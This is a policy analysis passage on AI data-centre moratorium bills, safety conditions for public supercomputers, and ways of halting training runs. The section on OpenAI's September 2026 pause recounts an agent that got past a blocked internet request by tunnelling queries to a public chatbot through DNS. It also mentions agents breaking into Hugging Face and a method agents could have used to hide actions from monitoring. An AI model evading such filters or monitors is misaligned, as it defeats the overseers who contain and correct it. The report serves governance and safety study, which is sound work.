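Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology and that a few billionaires should not decide its course. Ocasio-Cortez blames surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills on the lack of federal law, and wants expansion to stop until that law exists (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). The bill also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, though both said this depended on other countries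 doing the same.

That condition is the main point of dispute. Critics in both parties say a pause could give China the advantage, according to Fine Day Radio's *Progressive lawmakers propose halt to new AI data centers nationwide*. To address this, the bill would ban exports of chips and servers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would put less pressure on China, which makes its own AI chips, than on countries that rely on American hardware, including allies. The EU's gigafactories will run mostly on American chips, and they would probably lose their supply because EU law does not require governments to approve AI models before release.

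The objection that a pause would help China is weak against a short pause, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but much stronger against a pause with no end date. China's AI capacity grew 2.5-fold in the year to March 2026, and at that rate it would be about six times larger after two years.

The bill would affect safety only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to want a safety law, because they could not build again without one. It contains no power to halt a running machine, so companies could keep training models in the centres they already run. It also has no exemption for research machines, so a large enough upgrade at a university centre would have to wait too.

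The bill has not come to a vote. Support is growing, and on 17 November several leading and incoming House Democrats called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and President Trump could veto the bill. In September the House voted 417–3 for a far milder measure, which would have state regulators consider making centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Even this measure stalled in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

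### A date, a threshold or a new law

| Pause | What ends it | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, 2019 | The government's own review | Replaced by competitions in 2022 |
| Ireland, 2021 | A new policy from the regulator | Replaced in December 2025 |
| Michigan bill | 1 April 2027 | Introduced |
| Maine bill | November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New York bill | One year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
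| New York order | A final environmental study | In force |
| Virginia bill | A cleared backlog of grid connections, or 1 July 2028 | Defeated |
| Texas grid pause | An audit | In force |
| Texas, promised pause | New state law | Due from January 2027 |
| Federal bill | New federal laws | No vote |

A fixed end date for a pause on approvals is the easiest for developers to plan around, and it prevents the pause from continuing through neglect. But the pause then ends even if the rules are not ready.

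If a pause lasts until a study or audit is finished, officials control when it ends. Hochul expects the environmental study to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline, and the Singaporean and Irish reviews each took more than two years. Officials can also end a pause too early. The Texas environmental agency restarted permits because ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities, although it had not yet published any findings. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* quotes campaigners calling this "political theatre".

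Requiring a new law to end a pause gives the strongest assurance that rules will come first, but also carries the greatest risk that the pause never ends. The Texas legislature's session closes on 31 May, so Hinojosa will soon have to decide what to do if it passes nothing. The federal conditions are less binding than they look, because a later Congress could lift the moratorium with a one-line law and ignore the rest. The bill would mainly change the default, so that companies would need Congress to act before they could build.

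Only the Virginia bill used a measured threshold for the whole state, with a date as a fallback. Ireland's new policy applies thresholds to each project, so a developer who supplies enough power does not have to wait for anyone else. This works because engineers can measure megawatt-hours. The federal bill requires AI products to be "safe and effective", which has no such measure, and leaves a future Congress to decide what would count.

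## How a safety condition or a halt would work on public compute

Users of publicly supported computers, including those in Bristol and Haenam, can train a large model without first showing anyone that it is safe. A safety condition, like Singapore's limit on wasted electricity, needs something that an outsider can check and somebody able and willing to impose a penalty.

### Four places to attach a condition

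| Place | What someone can check | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site lease | Security of the buildings, number of chips, terms in customers' contracts | The public body that owns the land | Daily fines, no further land or power, and finally the end of the lease |
| Funding contract | Safety plans, test results, incident reports | The funding body and its auditors | It withholds the next payment |
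| Access terms | The project's purpose, data, GPU-hours and test results | The body that allocates the hours, with a safety reviewer | It suspends the project or takes back unused hours |
| Daily operation | Which account runs which job, on how many GPUs, with what outside connections | The operator's staff | They stop the job |

A lease reaches furthest because it covers every machine on the site, including privately funded ones. As at Paducah, though, a tenant that only rents out chips would have to include the safety terms in every customer's contract. The penalty is harder to get right, because no government would evict the tenant of a $100 billion campus over one missed test, and the tenant would know it. A daily fine, or a refusal to release the next block of land or power, would be more credible.

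A funding contract gives the government leverage only while it still owes money. In the earlier example of an EU gigafactory, public funders owe the consortium €80 million a year for five years, and they could withhold part of that until they received test results.

Contracts can also discourage halts by accident. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) sets out the terms on which EPCC ran ARCHER and was preparing to run its successor, ARCHER2. The ARCHER contract scored EPCC on how fast it answered phones, closed queries and registered users, so a long closure carried almost no penalty. The ARCHER2 contract adds a 96.5% availability threshold, and a two-week halt would cut a quarter's availability to about 85%. The contract may excuse outages that the funder approves, but anyone who adds a safety condition should write that exception in, or the operator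 will hesitate when it needs to act quickly.

Duties on the person who trains the model belong most naturally in the access terms. UKRI can already pause a project for urgent national needs, and Bristol can close the account of a user whose work endangers others, but neither rule requires a safety test. The threat of losing free GPU-hours is a strong deterrent, since the largest AIRR award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, costs the public about £1.8 million to provide.

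The operator's staff can act within minutes, but they know the least about the model. Their records show that an account is using 320 GPUs, but not what the model has learned to do. OpenAI avoids this problem by assessing safety in advance. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company links every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough to go ahead. A public operator could apply the same rule to large jobs without its staff having to judge any model.

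### A sample clause for a large training run

The following clause is an illustration, written for the access terms of a machine like Isambard-AI:

1. *Threshold.* This clause applies to any user who plans to spend more than 500,000 GPU-hours on training one model. The operator adds up all hours spent on the same model, whichever account they come from, and converts them into hours on an Nvidia H100.
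2. *Evidence.* Before the run starts, the user submits a safety case. It includes a plan for testing whether the model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and a list of everything the model can reach outside the machine. The user repeats the tests after each quarter of the planned hours. The operator keeps the logs in storage that no user can edit.
3. *Reviewer.* The national AI safety institute accepts or rejects the safety case within 15 working days and each set of test results within five. A separate panel reviews the institute's own runs.
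4. *Consequence.* If results are late or the reviewer rejects them, the operator stops all jobs on the model within an hour and blocks anyone from copying it off the machine. The user may appeal to the panel, which decides within ten working days. A user who loses the appeal loses the remaining hours.

The threshold uses GPU-hours because operators already count them. At Isambard-AI's full theoretical speed, 500,000 GPU-hours is about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, a little below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Few British users would reach the threshold, since the average start-up asked for 335,000 hours. Converting to H100 hours matters because, by EuroHPC's scoring, about 69,000 hours on a Vera Rubin chip would be enough to reach the threshold.

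The evidence rules borrow from the training guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend write-once storage for records of what agents do, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation. The clause requires repeated tests because testing only at the start would miss abilities that appear during training. It also blocks copying of the model, because the latest saved version stays in storage after a job is stopped, and the user could otherwise download it and continue training elsewhere.

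The reviewer should be separate from the body that awarded the compute hours. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A minister who had just announced support for a start-up would be badly placed to have the power to reject such advice.

The user would lose up to three weeks before starting, and some computing time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said its own monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored, which included running models but not the rest of training. If a project of 500,000 GPU-hours spent half its time running the model with tools, similar monitoring would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, worth £63,000.

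Suppose a start-up has 60,000 GPU-hours and wants to help design vaccines. It downloads a published model that took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and trains it further on virology data. This further training uses an eighth of the threshold and adds less than 2% to the model's original total, so the clause does not apply. Yet the resulting model could be more useful to someone building a pathogen than anything the start-up could have trained from scratch.

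One fix would be to count the calculations that went into the original model. This would cover the vaccine start-up, but also everyone who adapts a strong published model to translate documents or answer customers' questions. If 200 projects a year adapted such models and each review took five days, the institute would need four or five people for these reviews alone.

A narrower fix would also apply the clause to any run, whatever its size, that further trains a model above 10²⁵ calculations on data about pathogens, toxic chemicals or methods of attacking computers. The operator cannot detect this from GPU-hours, so it would rely on the user's declaration and on spot checks of the data. A dishonest user might well evade both.

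Even if the start-up is honest, the reviewer has a difficult decision. The tests will probably show that the model is good at virology, since that is its purpose. Rejecting the project would stop useful medical work, but approving it without limits would let the start-up publish the model's files. The sensible decision is to approve the training but keep the model on a controlled server for vetted laboratories. Bristol's ordinary users must make their results freely available, so the clause should also say that the reviewer's limits override any duty to publish. The thresholds only determine which projects are reviewed closely, so the quality of the decision depends on the reviewer.

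### Stopping work on a running machine

On a shared supercomputer, a program called a scheduler queues jobs and assigns GPUs to them. Each job carries an account name, so the operator can cancel one user's work and leave everyone else's running. Other ways of halting work affect the whole machine. The costs below assume a £300 million machine with a five-year life, for which each idle day costs about £164,000.

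| Method | When it takes effect | Cost of the stop itself | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel one user's jobs | Within minutes | That user's work since the last save | The operator must know which jobs to stop |
| Cancel every job | Within minutes | About £3,400 if all jobs save hourly | Everyone loses the machine |
| Drain the machine (start nothing new and let running jobs finish) | When the longest job ends | About £575,000 with week-long jobs | A dangerous job can run to the end |
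| Cut outside connections | Within minutes | Little, unless jobs need outside data | Work continues inside |

Draining wastes more GPU time when jobs are longer. If every job lasts a week and the jobs started at different times, they have 3.5 days left on average, so their GPUs stand idle for an average of 3.5 days before the last job finishes. Cancelling the jobs would waste just as much, because an average of 3.5 days of completed work would be lost unless users had saved it. Large training jobs normally save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and with hourly saves the average loss falls to half an hour. Draining could take up to a week in this example, so it suits planned maintenance but is nearly useless in an emergency.

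The idle days after a halt cost far more than the stop. Two idle weeks would cost about £2.3 million. A 5-megawatt machine would save some £24,000 a day in electricity at an illustrative £200 per megawatt-hour, reducing the loss to just under £2 million. Stopping only a user with 320 GPUs for two weeks would leave at most £135,000 worth of capacity idle, and queued jobs would use most of it.

Halting a whole machine for two weeks a year would take up less than 4% of its time. Even ARCHER, a busy machine, left 12% of its time unused in the first quarter of 2020. Operators also routinely halt small parts of a machine. For example, ARCHER2's alert log includes a notice that staff would take some of its computers out of service because forecast heat might overload the cooling.

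### The closures of May 2020

In May 2020 attackers broke into academic supercomputers across Europe, apparently with stolen login credentials, and several operators took their machines offline. EPCC closed ARCHER from 11 to 21 May. The Jülich research centre in Germany shut down three systems and the Technical University in Dresden shut down one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. EGI (2020), a federation of research computing centres, said that some of the intruders had installed cryptocurrency-mining software. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, suspected the mining was camouflage.

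The operators stopped work in stages. At ARCHER they blocked logins and new jobs on 11 May but let running and queued jobs continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) describe the same approach on the original Isambard, a much smaller machine than Isambard-AI, where staff cleared the last jobs on the Wednesday and began installing fixes. This was reasonable when the concern was unauthorised access, but if the concern were a model in training, the operator would have to stop the job first.

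*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives a timeline for Balena, Bath's supercomputer. The first warning reached Davenport's team at 23:23 on 11 May, under a vague subject line. The next evening he authorised a block on outgoing connections three minutes after the system administrator recommended it. At 14:40 on 13 May the administrator concluded that attackers had broken in, and the machine was offline by 15:27, 47 minutes later and 40 hours after the first warning. Bath had no incident plan for the machine, and mail filters had marked the team's own messages as spam. ARCHER's operators had heard of the attack only through a chain of suppliers that began at Jülich.

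Restarting the systems was harder than stopping them. EPCC reset every user's password and login key, restored ARCHER's local files to their state before the break-in and scanned the rest. The resets raised self-service requests from 226 in April to 2,476 in May. Bath reopened Balena on 22 May without knowing which flaw the attackers had used, so it could not be sure it had fixed that flaw.

ARCHER's reported utilisation for May was 80%, only three points below April, although it was closed to users for about a third of the month. Either queued jobs kept it busy or the figure excludes time offline. A funder who looks only at utilisation could therefore miss a halt.

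### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

The most relevant halt of AI training so far took place at a private company. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run, which was supposed to have no live internet access, reached the internet through the DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that after a filter blocked its direct request, the agent used the DNS to send questions to a public chatbot. When a test question returned an answer, it sent 18 more. An operator who cuts a machine's outside connections also has to account for indirect routes like this one.

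The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

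OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and most use of tools for its most capable models. It made restarting conditional on confirming the repair and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps. Its test agents found several previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and training resumed on 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The company abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped.

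These conditions are better than the ones Bath could set in 2020, because OpenAI knew which gap it had to close. It had also learned to restart in stages after an earlier incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It reviewed paused work one job at a time and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Public operators could restart work in the same order.

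In November OpenAI described its permanent halt system in *Control Room*. A researcher's job gets an identification number from a central system. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. A stop order cancels the permission, so it works even if the job's own code is faulty. Output stops within 35 seconds rather than immediately because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If the central system fails, the software rejects every request.

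A public centre could copy the identification numbers and the refusal by default, but it would have to change the design. Control Room controls the output of models, and the early phase of training, in which a model learns from stored text, doesn't need that output. An operator would have to stop that phase through the scheduler.

The episode is also limited as a precedent for public machines because OpenAI chose both when to stop and when to restart. Outside checks have been partial. Two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including a method agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

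### Redirected machines and staged deliveries

A government can also change what a machine works on without stopping it. In spring 2020 EPCC set up high-priority queues on ARCHER for urgent Covid-19 projects. Jobs in such a queue run first, so other users wait longer. In the United States, the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM set up a consortium in March 2020 that pooled time on government, university and company supercomputers for research on the virus.

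Conversely, the scheduler can hold a project's new jobs while the project is under review. But a halt in one emergency can disrupt the response to another. ARCHER was in use for coronavirus research when it closed that May, and The Independent reported suggestions that the attack could have delayed the studies. A halt plan should therefore list the work that must move to another machine.

The American government has released chips to the Gulf in stages, using export licences to control supply. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling,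 G42's chips would use about 70 megawatts, or less than 2% of the campus's planned power.

These security conditions do not limit what the companies may train, but the same method would work equally well for a safety condition. A government that has delivered 2% of the chips can withhold the rest if the buyer breaks the rules. Recovering chips already running in another country would be much harder.

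### Proposals for using compute as a point of control

Researchers have proposed similar controls for all large machines. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell, regulators can count chips, and very few companies make the best ones. They also warn that these controls could harm privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. A high threshold like the one in the sample clause follows that advice.

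*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes a central role for companies that rent out chips. They would secure the machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and sometimes enforce the rules. A national computing centre already does much of this, so it could test the full set of duties with little new law.

Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check on developers who might lie about their training runs. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run. This would help with the sample clause's main weakness, which is that it relies on declarations, but adding it to a public machine would require new software and probably new hardware.

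In September 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for kill switches built into AI hardware, along with sensors that detect abnormal behaviour, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He said most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware will follow instructions. An operator who can cut the building's power has less need of such a switch, though software controls would be a poor last resort if a model could tamper with them.

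Laws and company policies use two kinds of trigger for safety requirements. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set thresholds by the number of calculations, which is easy to estimate but only loosely related to danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is based on what a model can do, and requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level. Since August 2026 the company has been revising that framework to cover training more fully. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is tied to the legal compute thresholds. The sample clause combines both kinds of trigger, using GPU-hours to decide who needs a review and capability tests to decide the outcome.

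### Objections

The objection that public machines are too small a share of the world's computing is largely correct, and most users of the British machines would never reach the sample threshold. Conditions on these machines would still let a government learn what a review costs and how often it raises a false alarm before asking private companies to accept one. Conditions in leases and funding contracts could also apply to a centre's paying customers, who take about 85% of the computing time in the gigafactory example.

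Users could also move to private clouds, and how many did would depend on what they had to give up. A British start-up with a million free GPU-hours would have to find at least £1.26 million to replace them, a high price to avoid a three-week review. In India the subsidy on 500,000 H100-hours is worth at most ₹31 million, or about $330,000, and a company racing a competitor might well give that up to avoid the delay. Users with something to hide are the most likely to leave, so the condition would keep public money out of dangerous projects without preventing them. Preventing them would require duties on private clouds, as Heim and colleagues propose.

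A harder problem is that nobody can measure safety the way engineers measure electricity. The clause therefore covers actions that can be checked, such as whether the user ran the tests and whether the operator stopped the job within an hour. A user could comply and still produce a dangerous model. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Its September safety case wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

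Some useful conditions are nearly as measurable as power. OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A public operator could require the same isolation for runs above the threshold, and an outside team could test it. A successful break-in would show that the barrier is inadequate, though a failed attempt would not prove that it will hold. If a government could add only one condition, isolation would probably be the best choice, because it limits the damage even when tests of the model itself are wrong.

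Finally, a government that wants growth is a poor enforcer, because the ministry that halts a national project also has to explain the delay to the public and hear complaints from the start-ups it has funded. It could help to have permission for a large run expire after each quarter of its hours unless the reviewer renews it. An official who wanted the run to continue would then have to act and leave a record, whereas under most contracts an official can let a problem pass by doing nothing. The operator could also publish every halt and exception. A new government could still delete the safety clause, as President Trump did with the evaluation term in Biden's leases for federal land.
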